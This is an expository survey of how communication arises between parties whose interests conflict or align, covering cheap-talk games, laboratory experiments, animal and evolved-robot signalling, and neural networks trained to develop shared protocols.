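The temptation to exaggerate can hurt the sender as well as the receiver. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, notes that a sender may do worse than it would if it could bind itself to the truth. In the worked example, the sender's expected loss exceeds the receiver's by *b*², provided the receiver responds sensibly. At *b* = 0.05, the sender loses about 0.018 in the best equilibrium, but would lose only *b*², or 0.0025, if it had to be honest.

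Commitment does not always lead to honesty. In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender chooses a reporting rule before learning the truth and must stick to it. Garrido-Merchán works through their example of a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Under cheap talk, the prosecutor would call everyone guilty and the judge would acquit them all. If the prosecutor instead commits to an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones, half of the flagged defendants are guilty. The judge therefore convicts all of them, and the conviction rate rises to 60%. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, exactly as often as by acquitting everyone, so commitment makes the messages credible but benefits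 only the prosecutor.

Frechette (2017) reported a laboratory test in which commitment made senders reveal more when receivers could not verify their messages, though still less than the theory predicts.

Repeated play can restore exact honesty if the receiver learns the truth after each round. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and both sides babble for ever after the first lie. A successful lie saves the sender at most *b*² once, while each later round of babbling costs it an extra 1/12. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so honesty pays if

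*b*² ≤ δ / (12(1 − δ)).

At *b* = 0.05, a 3% chance of another round is enough to keep the sender honest. Even at *b* = 0.25, where a single round allows only babbling, a 3/7 chance is enough. The sender tells the truth only so that the receiver will keep listening. Unlike in the games with possible enemies, the receiver has no doubts about the sender's motives.

Although extra channel capacity is useless, an unreliable channel can sometimes help. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one type of sender wants the receiver to recognise it, while a second type wants to stay unrecognised and would imitate the first if staying silent revealed its type. With a perfect channel, the sender cannot influence the receiver at all. This changes if the only possible message is a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. When no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether the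 first type's pigeon was lost or the second type never sent one. The second type can therefore stay silent without being recognised and has no need to imitate the first. The average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25 for both sides.

### Tests with people

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, ran the first direct test. They used four possible states and four actions, and varied how far the sender's preferred action lay from the receiver's. In each session, four senders and four receivers played twelve rounds with changing partners. A message could name one state or a run of neighbouring states.

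Dickhaut and colleagues found that as preferences diverged, messages became less informative, as the theory predicts, and actions matched states less often. The difference in actions was weak between neighbouring levels of conflict and clear only between distant ones. The design made it hard to tell which equilibrium people were playing, because with four states, a receiver who learns nothing does equally well by choosing 2 or 3. If the receiver breaks such ties by following the message, babbling looks like full honesty half the time.

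Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, avoided this problem by using the states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and letting receivers choose any whole number from 1 to 9. The sender wanted the receiver's choice to be *d* above the state, with *d* set at 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. Senders could name a single state or tell the computer to pick one at random from a list. The main sessions involved 92 participants, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and no two people met more than once. The theory allows full honesty at *d* = 0.5, two messages at 1.2 and 2, and only babbling, in which messages carry no information, at 4.

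The next table gives the correlations Cai and Wang predicted from the most informative equilibrium, followed by those they observed. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| *d* | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
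| 1.2 | 0.75 → 0.90 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 → 0.39 | 0 → 0.54 | 0 → 0.21 |

All three observed correlations fall as the conflict grows, which supports Crawford and Sobel's main prediction. At *d* = 1.2 and *d* = 2, messages followed the truth and receivers followed messages more closely than predicted, but the final actions matched the truth slightly less well than predicted. All three correlations exceeded the prediction only at *d* = 4.

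Part of the excess communication at the middle levels comes from an assumption about wording. At *d* = 2, the equilibrium sender reports state 1 separately and groups the other four together. Cai and Wang assumed that the sender lists all four and lets the computer choose one, which weakens the correlation between state and message. If the sender said "9" for all four instead, the receiver would learn exactly as much, but the predicted correlation would be 0.71 rather than 0.50, close to the observed 0.73. At *d* = 1.2, the same change raises the prediction from 0.75 to 0.87, against an observed 0.90. At *d* = 4, the sender conveys no information in equilibrium, so wording doesn't affect the prediction, and the evidence for excess communication is strongest there.

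The extra communication at *d* = 4 did not help the receivers. They earned an average of 65.8 points, but would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, compared with 29.5 under babbling. This is manipulation in the sense that information was passed, the senders benefited, and the receivers ended up worse off than if nothing had been sent. The messages were still useful to a receiver who discounted them correctly. When the message was 5, for instance, the true state averaged 3.25. Many receivers took messages too literally, and Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds.

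They explain the pattern by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. The next senders exaggerate to exploit believers, the next receivers allow for the exaggeration, and so on. About three-quarters of the participants fitted one of these types. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested this kind of explanation against a preference for honesty. The vast majority of truthful choices in their strategic game were the best replies to what the senders believed about their opponents, which favours limited reasoning.

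In their survey, Blume and colleagues concluded that people in games with one sender and one receiver systematically communicate more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same among Taiwanese participants. The survey's one exception is *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?*, a 2016 experiment in which people sold advice and often gave poor advice even when they gained nothing by it. In *Strategic information transmission and social preferences* (2025), the same four researchers, Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, mixed rounds of aligned and conflicting interests and again found more miscommunication than earlier experiments had. Some senders deceived receivers whose interests matched their own.

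These findings conflict less than they seem to. When the theory predicts complete honesty, any mistake or spite counts as too little communication, but almost any honesty or trust counts as too much if the prediction is babbling. Cai and Wang themselves found less communication than predicted at *d* = 0.5 and more at *d* = 4.

It is less clear whether the excess lasts. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, paired each receiver with two senders whose biases were private, and found that exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down. Blume and colleagues, by contrast, describe a 2001 experiment in which one type of sender still got its favourite action every time in the last five of forty rounds, although no equilibrium allows this.

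Most of these participants shared a language from the start. Two experiments by Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong and colleagues, both described in the survey, come closer to starting without one. In the first, six senders and six receivers played a two-state game with identical payoffs and two symbols that had no agreed meaning. The players could see which symbols senders had used for each state in earlier rounds. Their success rate, averaged over fifteen groups, rose from 48% in the first round to 95% in the twentieth. The second, the 2001 experiment, used three states and several levels of conflict. Even with meaningless symbols, senders in one state tended to distinguish themselves from senders in the other two, as a theory of partial common interest predicted. But every group first played twenty rounds with aligned interests, so the players had time to settle on meanings before the conflict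 began.

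## Signals between rivals in evolved populations and robots, 1978 to 2016

Animals start without a language, and many of their signals pass between rivals. In *Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?* (1978), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that natural selection favours a signal if it makes the receiver do something that helps the sender reproduce, whether or not the receiver learns anything true. They were attacking the view that signals are messages about the sender's mood or next move, which students of animal behaviour had come to hold, as *Redefining animal signaling* (2010) recounts. A male cricket, for example, gets a female to walk to his burrow by singing, without having to drag her there. Receivers leave fewer offspring if responding to a signal harms them, so selection also favours resistance, and senders evolve louder and more repetitive signals in response.

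In a 1984 sequel, Krebs and Dawkins added that signals should shrink to low-effort "conspiratorial whispers" where both sides gain from the response. On their account, a shared interest affects a signal's form more than whether it exists. *A primer on animal communication* (2013) lists their 1978 paper among proposals to drop, play down or supplement the idea of information in explaining signals. Krebs and Dawkins argued without a formal model and did not settle whether an arms race between senders and receivers ends with receivers ignoring the signal.

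Later writers cite Martin Nowak and David Krakauer's *The Evolution of Language* (1999) for the view that language needs cooperation. In its mathematical model, individuals associate sounds with objects, and those who communicate better leave more offspring, who learn their parents' associations. Stable associations evolve, but mishearing limits how many objects the population can name with single sounds, and combining sounds into words overcomes that limit. Nowak and Krakauer assumed that speaker and listener both earn a reward whenever the listener understands, so their model does not test what happens without this shared reward. They remarked that language would require cooperation if only the listener benefited.

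### Information under pure conflict

In the two-state game with opposed payoffs, every equilibrium is a babbling one, in which the symbols carry no information. But symbols can still carry information in a population that never reaches equilibrium. The sender keeps changing which symbol it uses for each state to mislead the receiver, and the receiver keeps changing its interpretation to match. If both adjust gradually, their strategies cycle around babbling without settling there, and the symbols carry some information at almost every moment.

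The philosopher Elliott Wagner found a more complicated version of this in *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012). The game is zero-sum, which means that one side's gain is always the other's loss, and its payoffs resemble those of rock-paper-scissors. Large populations of senders and receivers change by the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a strategy spreads faster the further its payoff exceeds the population's average. The populations move chaotically and never settle, yet the messages carry partial information about the state. (Later experiments found cycling in Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, as well.)

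This contradicts the claim that no information can pass between complete opponents, but neither side profits from the information in the long run. Receivers exploit the senders for a while, and the senders then mislead them. If every strategy is present at the start, a population following the replicator dynamics does at least as well in the long run as it would have with any one fixed strategy. Receivers and senders can therefore each secure the payoff they would get without messages, and since their payoffs add up to a constant, neither side can average more than that.

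### An index of common interest

Most pairs of animals are neither perfect allies nor complete opponents. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, devised a number, *C*, for the range in between. In each state, they compare how the sender and the receiver rank the receiver's possible actions. With three actions there are three pairs to compare, and each pair on which the two rankings disagree counts as 1. If τ is the average number of disagreements per state, then

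*C* = 1 − τ/3.

Suppose the three states are equally likely. In the first, the sender likes action 2 best, then 1, then 3, while the receiver likes 3 best, then 2, then 1. They agree that 2 is better than 1 but disagree about the other two pairs. If they agree completely in the second state and disagree about two pairs in the third, τ is 4/3 and *C* is 5/9. With equally likely states, *C* is the share of the nine comparisons on which the two sides agree, so it can take ten values from 0 to 1.

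The index depends on how the players rank the actions, not on the size of their payoffs. In the earlier two-state game, a sender with a bonus of 0.4 for the first action still ranks the actions as the receiver does, so *C* is 1, as it would be without the bonus. A bonus above 1 reverses the sender's ranking in one state and lowers *C* to ½.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 games at each of the ten levels of *C*, with three states, three signals, three actions and random payoffs from 0 to 99. They searched each game for an equilibrium in which the receiver's actions depend on the state, which can happen only if the receiver uses the sender's signals. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose at every step in *C*. It did not reach 100% even at *C* = 1, because in about one game in nine the same action is best for the receiver in every state, so the signals can't help it choose.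 The search can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher.

A few games had an informative equilibrium even at *C* = 0, where the two rankings are exactly reversed in every state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple example. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Action 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
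| Action 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In equilibrium, the sender uses signal A in state 1, signal B in state 3, and either signal with equal probability in state 2. The receiver responds to A with action 1, and to B with action 2 two-thirds of the time and action 3 otherwise. In state 1, the receiver would get a payoff of 6 from action 3 but only 5 from action 1. However, one in three A signals comes from state 2, where action 3 yields 0 and action 1 yields 4. This ambiguity protects the sender from exploitation by making action 1 the receiver's better response to A.

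The actions carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify it exactly. Neither side benefits from this information, since the sender averages 3 and the receiver 3.33, the same as if the receiver heard no signals and always took action 1.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez recognised that *C* = 0 is a weak test of conflict, since both sides in this example are nearly content with action 1 in state 1. They therefore built a stricter index, which also takes into account whether an action is better or worse for each side than the average for that state, and constructed a game with informative signals that scores zero on that too. With these signals, the receiver averages 5.05 instead of 5, and the sender 3.48 instead of at most 3.33. Both sides can thus benefit slightly even when their rankings of the actions are opposed in every state, because they may care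 most about different states. In a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is always an equal loss for the other, no common benefit is possible, and Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that informative equilibria exist there.

### Whether evolution finds the signals

An equilibrium may exist without evolution ever reaching it. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, therefore let populations of senders and receivers evolve by the replicator dynamics. They again used 1,500 random games at each level of *C* and started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, for a total of 15 million runs. They set a generous threshold, counting a run as communication if the actions at the end carried more than a thousandth of a bit of information about the state.

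The share of runs that passed it rose steadily with *C* and had a 0.999 correlation with the earlier shares of games that have an informative equilibrium. At *C* = 0, about 10,000 runs passed, at most 2% of the total. None of them was approaching an equilibrium. Most were cycling, and others seemed chaotic.

In one cycle, the information stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 bits while the strategies kept changing. The senders always used the first signal in state 3 and sometimes in state 2. When they used it less in state 2, it became better evidence for state 3, and the receivers shifted to the action that suited them in state 3 but was worst for the senders. That action was excellent for the senders in state 2, so they began to use the signal more often in state 2, and the receivers shifted back. The receivers' changes lagged the senders' by about three time units.

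Exploitation was only part of this, since the senders never used the first signal in state 1 and the receivers could always rely on it to rule that state out. Both sides also gained. At one point for which Martínez and Godfrey-Smith give the full strategies, the sender averages about 36.6 and the receiver 47.7. If the receiver heard nothing and chose its best single action, they would average 35.7 and 45.7. The cycle therefore does not show that communication can survive without any common benefit, although *C* is zero.

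Communication in the runs at *C* = 0 was also fragile. It disappeared from all of them when Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added a 0.5% chance of mutation to a random other strategy, although communication still generally rose with *C*. In one chaotic game, senders revealed the state perfectly about half the time, but only because strategies could recover from extremely small shares of the population. The perfect signalling disappeared when any strategy with a share below one in ten billion was treated as extinct. Real populations have mutations and are seldom large enough for a strategy to survive at such a small share, so lasting communication at *C* = 0 is probably rarer in nature than in these simulations.

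### Robots in search of food

In these models, a sender can reveal the state only through its choice of signal, but an animal also reveals information by where it goes and what it does. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) studied this richer setting with simulated robots in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, and later confirmed that the evolved behaviour worked in physical robots.

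Ten robots at a time moved around an arena three metres square that contained a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot gained a point for every moment at the food and lost one for every moment at the poison. It could also, without losing points, switch on a blue light that the others could see. A robot that drew others to the food risked its own place, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

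A small neural network controlled each robot, and the robot's genes set the network's 30 connection strengths. The genes were random at first, so the robots started with no evolved ability to find food or interpret a blue light. Over 500 generations, the more successful robots passed on their genes, with mutation and recombination.

Floreano and colleagues varied the conflict between robots in two ways. The ten robots in a colony were either clones or unrelated, and selection favoured either the best fifth of individuals or the members of the best fifth of colonies. Clones share an evolutionary interest because a gene that helps a robot's companions helps copies of itself. Under colony selection, even unrelated robots benefit when their companions do well. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with colonies whose blue lights were disabled.

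Working lights raised performance in three of the four combinations. Among clones under colony selection, robots signalled near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. They were attracted to blue light in all 12 food-signalling runs and avoided it in seven of the other eight. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 against 197.0, but no run switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. Evolution could keep the poorer of two conventions even when the robots' interests were fully aligned, because a robot that changed its signal alone would have misled companions that still responded in the old way.

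Robots signalled less often at the poison when they had only one source of common interest, either relatedness or colony selection. Clones under colony selection, which had both, lit up 82% of the time at the poison, compared with 18% for clones under individual selection and 24% for unrelated robots under colony selection. The lower rates also made the convention easier to abandon, and four runs from the latter two groups switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations.

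Unrelated robots under individual selection did worse with lights than without them. They tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs other robots were still attracted to the light. This is manipulation in the same sense as in the laboratory games. Floreano and colleagues suggested that robots first learned to approach blue light because it was a clue to where others were feeding, and that senders then exploited the habit.

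### Why the leak never closed

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested the first step of that explanation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They used unrelated robots under individual selection, and at first forced every robot to switch its blue light on at random half the time, so the lights did not depend on anything the robots sensed. But as the robots became better at finding food and staying near it, more lights shone around the food, and within ten generations the robots evolved to approach blue light.

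Mitri and colleagues measured this information by dividing a robot's view into quarters and recording how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the next brightest and so on. Their index is 0 if blue light is unrelated to the direction of the food and 1 if it predicts the direction perfectly. The index would be 0.12, for example, if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the other three 16% of the time.

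When the experimenters let the lights evolve, the index rose to 0.12 by generation 16, and robots crowded around the food. Robots that kept their lights off near the food then had an advantage. Light emission fell further near the food than elsewhere, and the index dropped steeply until about generation 46, then levelled off and stayed above zero through generation 500. The robots also remained attracted to blue light. On a scale where 1 means that they always approach it, their average attraction was 0.06, compared with 0.2 when the lights were random.

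Two things kept the information from vanishing, and the first was crowding. If eight robots feed with their lights on an eighth of the time, and the other two are elsewhere with theirs on half the time, then on average one light shines at the food and one elsewhere. But the feeding area covers only about 2% of the arena, so blue light is still far denser there. A robot that approaches blue light can benefit even though each feeding robot is dark most of the time.

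The second is that selection against revealing the food's location weakens as the lights reveal less. Emitting light near the food harms a robot only if others come, and others gain less by approaching lights that are less informative. Eventually the harm is so small that mutation restores light-emitting behaviour as fast as selection removes it. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time.

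The evidence for this second explanation is only suggestive. Selection against lighting up near the food was stronger when robots responded more to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. In a further test, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. Emission near the food fell by a third, as expected, but the information carried by the lights did not fall measurably. Fewer mutations also made the robots better foragers, so more of them gathered at the food, which offset their dimmer lights.

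### Information and benefit

These robots show positive signalling, because their lights depend on where they are, and positive listening, because the lights of others affect where they go. No robot has any belief that the others share its aims, and a robot at the food gains nothing by informing its rivals. If communication means information that passes through a channel and changes what a receiver does, then it requires neither a shared aim nor a belief in one. Wagner's populations support the same conclusion in a zero-sum game, though their information comes from strategies that keep changing, whereas the robots' information comes from behaviour that a sender cannot fully hide.

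Many biologists define signals more narrowly, calling a feature a signal only if it evolved because of its effect on receivers, and a cue if it informs them by accident, as the rustle of a mouse informs an owl. Random blue lights are a cue by this standard. Evolved lights are harder to classify, because selection shaped them for their effect on rivals, but mostly so that they revealed less. Some definitions also require both sides to benefit, and Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) later separated communication from manipulation in neural networks on similar grounds in *Emergent Communication under Competition*.

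If communication is defined as requiring mutual benefit, the claim that it needs overlapping interests becomes true largely by definition. The claim that overlapping interests help communication last is still substantive. When a sender loses by informing others, whether the receiver gets accurate information depends on how quickly the receiver adapts or on what the sender cannot conceal. When both gain, as among the cloned robots, a protocol can persist because neither side has reason to abandon it. This requires outcomes that benefit both sides, which the cloned robots had even though they were incapable of assuming a shared benefit.

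## Neural networks trained on one shared reward, from 2016

The cloned robots had a common interest because they had the same genes. Engineers can create a common interest between artificial neural networks more directly, by giving every agent the same reward. Foerster and colleagues did this in 2016, when they trained deep networks, which pass their input through several layers of adjustable connections, to develop their own communication protocols. The more successful of the two training methods they compared relies on the common aim both in the reward and in the way it corrects the sender.

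### Trial and error, or a correction from the receiver

In the first method, reinforced inter-agent learning, each agent's network estimates how much reward will follow from each action and each message. The agent usually picks the action and message with the highest estimates, then adjusts those estimates towards the reward it receives. A sender can therefore learn about a message only from what happens after sending it. Foerster and colleagues had to switch off a standard technique that retrains a network on stored experiences, because the partner's behaviour might have changed since those experiences were stored.

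The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning, joins the two networks during training, so that each message is a real number fed directly into the receiver's network. The receiver predicts the reward for its action, and the training program measures the error in that prediction. Neural networks normally learn by tracing such an error back through their layers to compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in each connection would affect the error. In this method the trace continues past the receiver's input into the sender's network, so it also shows how a different message would have made the receiver's prediction more accurate. After training, the networks are no longer joined, and each message is rounded to 0 or 1. Random noise in the channel during training pushes the messages towards two well-separated values, so rounding loses little information.

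Foerster and colleagues analysed a small game that shows why the gradient helps. The sender sees a digit *s*₁ and the receiver sees a digit *s*₂, each 0 or 1. The receiver gets one message and chooses an action *a*, which is 1 or 2. Both earn

*r* = (−1)^(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *a*),

which is +1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. Until the agents have a protocol, every message is followed by a win half the time and a loss half the time, whatever the sender saw. Every message is worth zero on average, and trial and error gives the sender no reason to prefer one to another.

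The gradient does not cancel out in this way. Suppose that raising the message happens to slightly increase the untrained receiver's predicted reward when *s*₂ + *a* is even, and slightly decrease it when the sum is odd. If *s*₁ is 0, the true reward is +1 for even sums and −1 for odd ones, so a higher message would improve both predictions. If *s*₁ is 1, the rewards are reversed and a lower message would improve both. Training therefore pushes the sender's messages for 0 and 1 apart from the start, although the average reward is still zero. If the receiver's network happened to start with the opposite bias, the code would be reversed.

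The larger tests followed the same pattern. In one, based on a riddle, a warden calls one randomly chosen prisoner each day into a room with a light switch. The prisoner can see the switch, flip it, and declare that every prisoner has now been in the room. All the prisoners gain if the declaration is true and lose if it is false. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal protocol within 5,000 games. The gradient method's solution used the switch to show whether one or two prisoners had already visited. With four prisoners, agents that had separate networks and learned by trial and error did no better than agents that could not communicate.

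In another test, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after receiving four binary signals, one at a time. Agents trained with the gradient method developed a binary code for the digits, while those trained by trial and error failed to learn the task.

The two methods also seem to produce different kinds of code. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) trained networks to pass on rules they had inferred. Networks trained on reward alone used a few labels, each covering many rules, and adding more rules added few labels. Training with gradients produced a graded map in which each rule had its own region.

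### Where the common aim enters

The gradient trains the sender to make the receiver's predictions more accurate, without using the sender's own reward. This does no harm when the rewards are identical, because a receiver with better predictions chooses better actions, and both agents benefit equally.

Suppose instead that the two networks play the manager and the finance director from Crawford and Sobel's model. The manager would earn more if the director slightly overestimated the cost of each project. But a gradient from the director's errors would train the manager's network to report the cost as exactly as the channel allows. The resulting protocol would be more honest than any equilibrium of the game, but only because the manager's messages would no longer reflect the manager's interests. Eccles and colleagues similarly write that passing gradients between agents "effectively models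 multiple agents as a single entity". A designer could pass back a gradient of the sender's own reward instead, but this would expose the inner workings of the receiver's network to a sender with a motive to mislead the receiver.

The choice of reward can also supply a motive that agents would otherwise lack. In one of Foerster and colleagues' games, each agent sees a coloured digit and can send a single binary signal before both agents act. The reward has one part for each agent. An agent that learns whether its partner's digit is odd or even can get an average of 2 points in its own part, and one that learns the digit's colour can get 1. The partner's part depends on the partner's own action, so with separate rewards the partner would have no direct reason to send either fact. Foerster and colleagues gave both agents the sum of the two parts, so each agent benefits when its signal helps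 the other.

Two other features of their training made agreement easier. In centralised training, one program with access to all the agents adjusts their networks, although the agents must later act separately. In parameter sharing, every agent uses the same network but also receives an identifying number, so it can still specialise. Parameter sharing sped up both methods in the three-prisoner riddle and was crucial for reaching the best protocol in the digit games.

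Agents can share parameters even when their aims conflict, as in programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. But sharing parameters removes much of the difficulty of reaching an agreement. When one prisoner's experience changes how the network uses the switch, the same change immediately applies to all the other prisoners.

### The referential game

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, did without gradients between agents and without parameter sharing, and kept only the common reward. They used a referential game, a version of Lewis's game in which the sender has to pick out an object for the receiver. Each round goes as follows:

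1. The program draws two photographs of different things, such as a cat and an apple, and makes one of them the target.
2. The sender sees both photographs, knows which is the target, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.
3. The receiver sees the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and chooses one.
4. Both earn 1 if the receiver chooses the target and 0 if it does not.

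The photographs showed 463 kinds of object. After training, the agents succeeded in 99% or 100% of test rounds in all eight versions of the set-up, compared with 50% for guessing. An existing image-recognition network helped them by first turning each photograph into a list of numbers, so the sender and receiver began with the same way of describing pictures but no agreed symbols.

The shared reward only loosely constrained what the symbols would mean. Senders built to compare the two pictures feature by feature used 38 or 58 of the 100 symbols. Senders with a general-purpose design used only two, and Lazaridou and colleagues found that these roughly separated living from non-living things. That distinction could not have separated two animals, so the senders' choice of symbol must also have depended on how the two pictures compared. Agents can win nearly every round with a code like this,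 even though it doesn't much resemble a vocabulary of nouns.

In a second version, the sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same kinds of object. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The success rate stayed between 92% and 100%, and the symbols followed broad categories slightly more closely. Lazaridou and colleagues describe the change as removing the fine detail of the pictures from the agents' common knowledge, by which they mean that the agents no longer see the same details. Neither network represents what the other knows or wants.

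Trial and error probably worked here because a receiver that guesses still wins half the time. Neither photograph is a better guess than the other, so the receiver gains by following even a faint regularity in the symbols. By contrast, nine guesses in ten were wrong in the digit-adding task that Eccles and colleagues' unaided learners failed to learn.

### Senders that presume a cooperative receiver

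Some researchers have built the shared-intent assumption into agents' reasoning. In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, Bhatt and Buro (2021) studied agents that "know that they are in a cooperative setting". This knowledge consists of a rule for choosing messages. The sender acts as if the receiver will try to infer from each message what the sender saw, and picks the message that makes the correct inference most likely.

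The sender starts with habits learned from reward, *p*(*m*|*s*), which give the probability of sending message *m* in state *s*. For each message it then calculates how probable the true state would seem to a receiver that knew these habits:

*p*(*s*|*m*) = *p*(*m*|*s*) *p*(*s*) / Σ *p*(*m*|*s*′) *p*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all the states *s*′. It sends the message with the highest result.

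Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the sender habitually uses message A 90% of the time in the first and 60% of the time in the second, and message B otherwise. Under Bhatt and Buro's rule, the sender instead chooses the message that, given these habits, makes the true state most probable. In the second state, A would give the truth a probability of 0.6/1.5, or 40%, while B would give it 0.4/0.5, or 80%, so the sender always chooses B. In the first state, A gives 60% and B gives 20%, so it always chooses A. Each message now identifies one state, even though the sender's habits differed only slightly between the two. The rule also gives the highest possible score to any message the sender never uses, which makes the sender try it.

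Bhatt and Buro tested the rule on games in which some mistakes lose more than others. In one game, the best action for a certain state earns only slightly more than a safer action that does less damage if the receiver has misread the message. Ordinary learners often got stuck. The receiver kept taking the safe action, so the sender had little reason to give that state its own message, and without such a message the receiver had no reason to take the risk. With the new rule, the agents reached the best protocol in all runs of this game and in nearly all runs on 2,000 games with random payoffs.

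The sender's premise is false, because the receiver in these experiments does not infer anything about the sender's state. It learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward after each message. The premise is still useful because it makes the sender use distinct messages, which the receiver can then learn. Senders that accurately modelled the receiver's current behaviour did worse, because the best message to send a receiver with bad habits often left those habits in place.

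A method can have this effect without presuming cooperation. In Treasure Hunt, the game in which one agent sees a treasure that only the other can reach, Bhatt and Buro's rule raised the number of successful runs from 5 to 11 out of 12. When Bhatt and Buro tried Eccles and colleagues' signalling term, which requires no assumption about the receiver, all 12 runs succeeded. Bhatt and Buro's rule would also be dangerous for a sender whose interests differed from the receiver's, because with enough messages available it gives every state its own message, including any the sender would do better to hide.

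### A shared reward without a protocol

Eccles and colleagues' failed runs on the digit task had already shown that identical rewards do not guarantee communication. Each of the two training terms they added helped on its own. In Treasure Hunt, the signalling term alone raised the success rate from 28% to 84%, and the listening term alone to 64%.

A third idea, rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, failed in all 50 runs on the digit task. Eccles and colleagues suggest that the most influential message may be the same whatever the sender has seen, so a reward for influence does not make messages informative.

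Eccles and colleagues tested whether the surviving protocols guided behaviour by taking control of the channel in Treasure Hunt and repeating the symbol most closely associated with one tunnel. In a typical successful pair, the receiver reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 without the intervention.

Lowe and colleagues argued for interventions of this kind because their own agents sent messages that looked informative but rarely affected the receiver's actions. Those agents did not share a reward, but the warning applies to any experiment. They measured the causal influence of communication by holding a game fixed, giving the receiver each possible message in turn, and recording how much its choice of action changed. The messages made almost no difference in 89% of cases in the smallest games and 99.9% in the largest.

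The agents may have ignored the messages because they did not need them. Both could see the full table of payoffs. When Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an agent's next action, it did about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message.

Simpler measures can also miss communication that is taking place. Suppose one agent always announces its next action truthfully, and the other always chooses the best reply. If the payoffs change at random, the best reply to the same announcement will vary from round to round. Over many rounds, the announcements and replies will appear unrelated, although every reply depended on an announcement. Cutting off the channel after training is not a reliable test either, because a neural network may perform badly on any unfamiliar input, even if the lost messages were meaningless.

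Networks can still fail to use the channel. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* describes networks trained on reward that sent the same message whatever the rule was. A pressure against uninformative messages, similar to Eccles and colleagues' signalling term, prevented this. Introducing the training experience in stages also prevented it.

All of these agents started with a channel available. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), the agents had to look for one. A receiver has to leave a maze by one of two exits, and only the sender, in a separate room, knows which is right. Messages get through only when both agents are in working phone booths. Both earn 1 if the receiver takes the right exit and lose 0.5 if it takes the wrong one, so a random choice earns 0.25 on average.

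Five existing methods all ended at 0.25, including two that used centralised training. Their senders never found the working booth, because going there does not increase the common reward until the sender has a code and the receiver can read it.

Lo and colleagues overcame this problem by training the agents in two stages. In the first, the agents earn a bonus for being in places where the sender's actions affect what the receiver observes, which brings them to the booths. This stage deliberately stops them from settling on a code, since one formed too early could be hard to change. In the second stage, they learn a code using Foerster and colleagues' gradient method. The pair then did far better than guessing, but did no better than guessing if either the bonus or the gradients were left out. The agents therefore needed a second incentive besides the shared reward, and the designers had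 to supply it. Calculating the bonus also requires a simulator for trying out the sender's possible actions.

### Pairs that cannot understand each other

Agents that have learned to communicate with each other may still be unable to communicate with anyone else. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without consulting. They score only if they pull the same lever. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Agents that train together soon agree on one of the nine and always earn 1 point. Agents from different training runs have usually agreed on different levers, and if each picks one of the nine at random, they average only 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one a stranger could single out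 from the rules.

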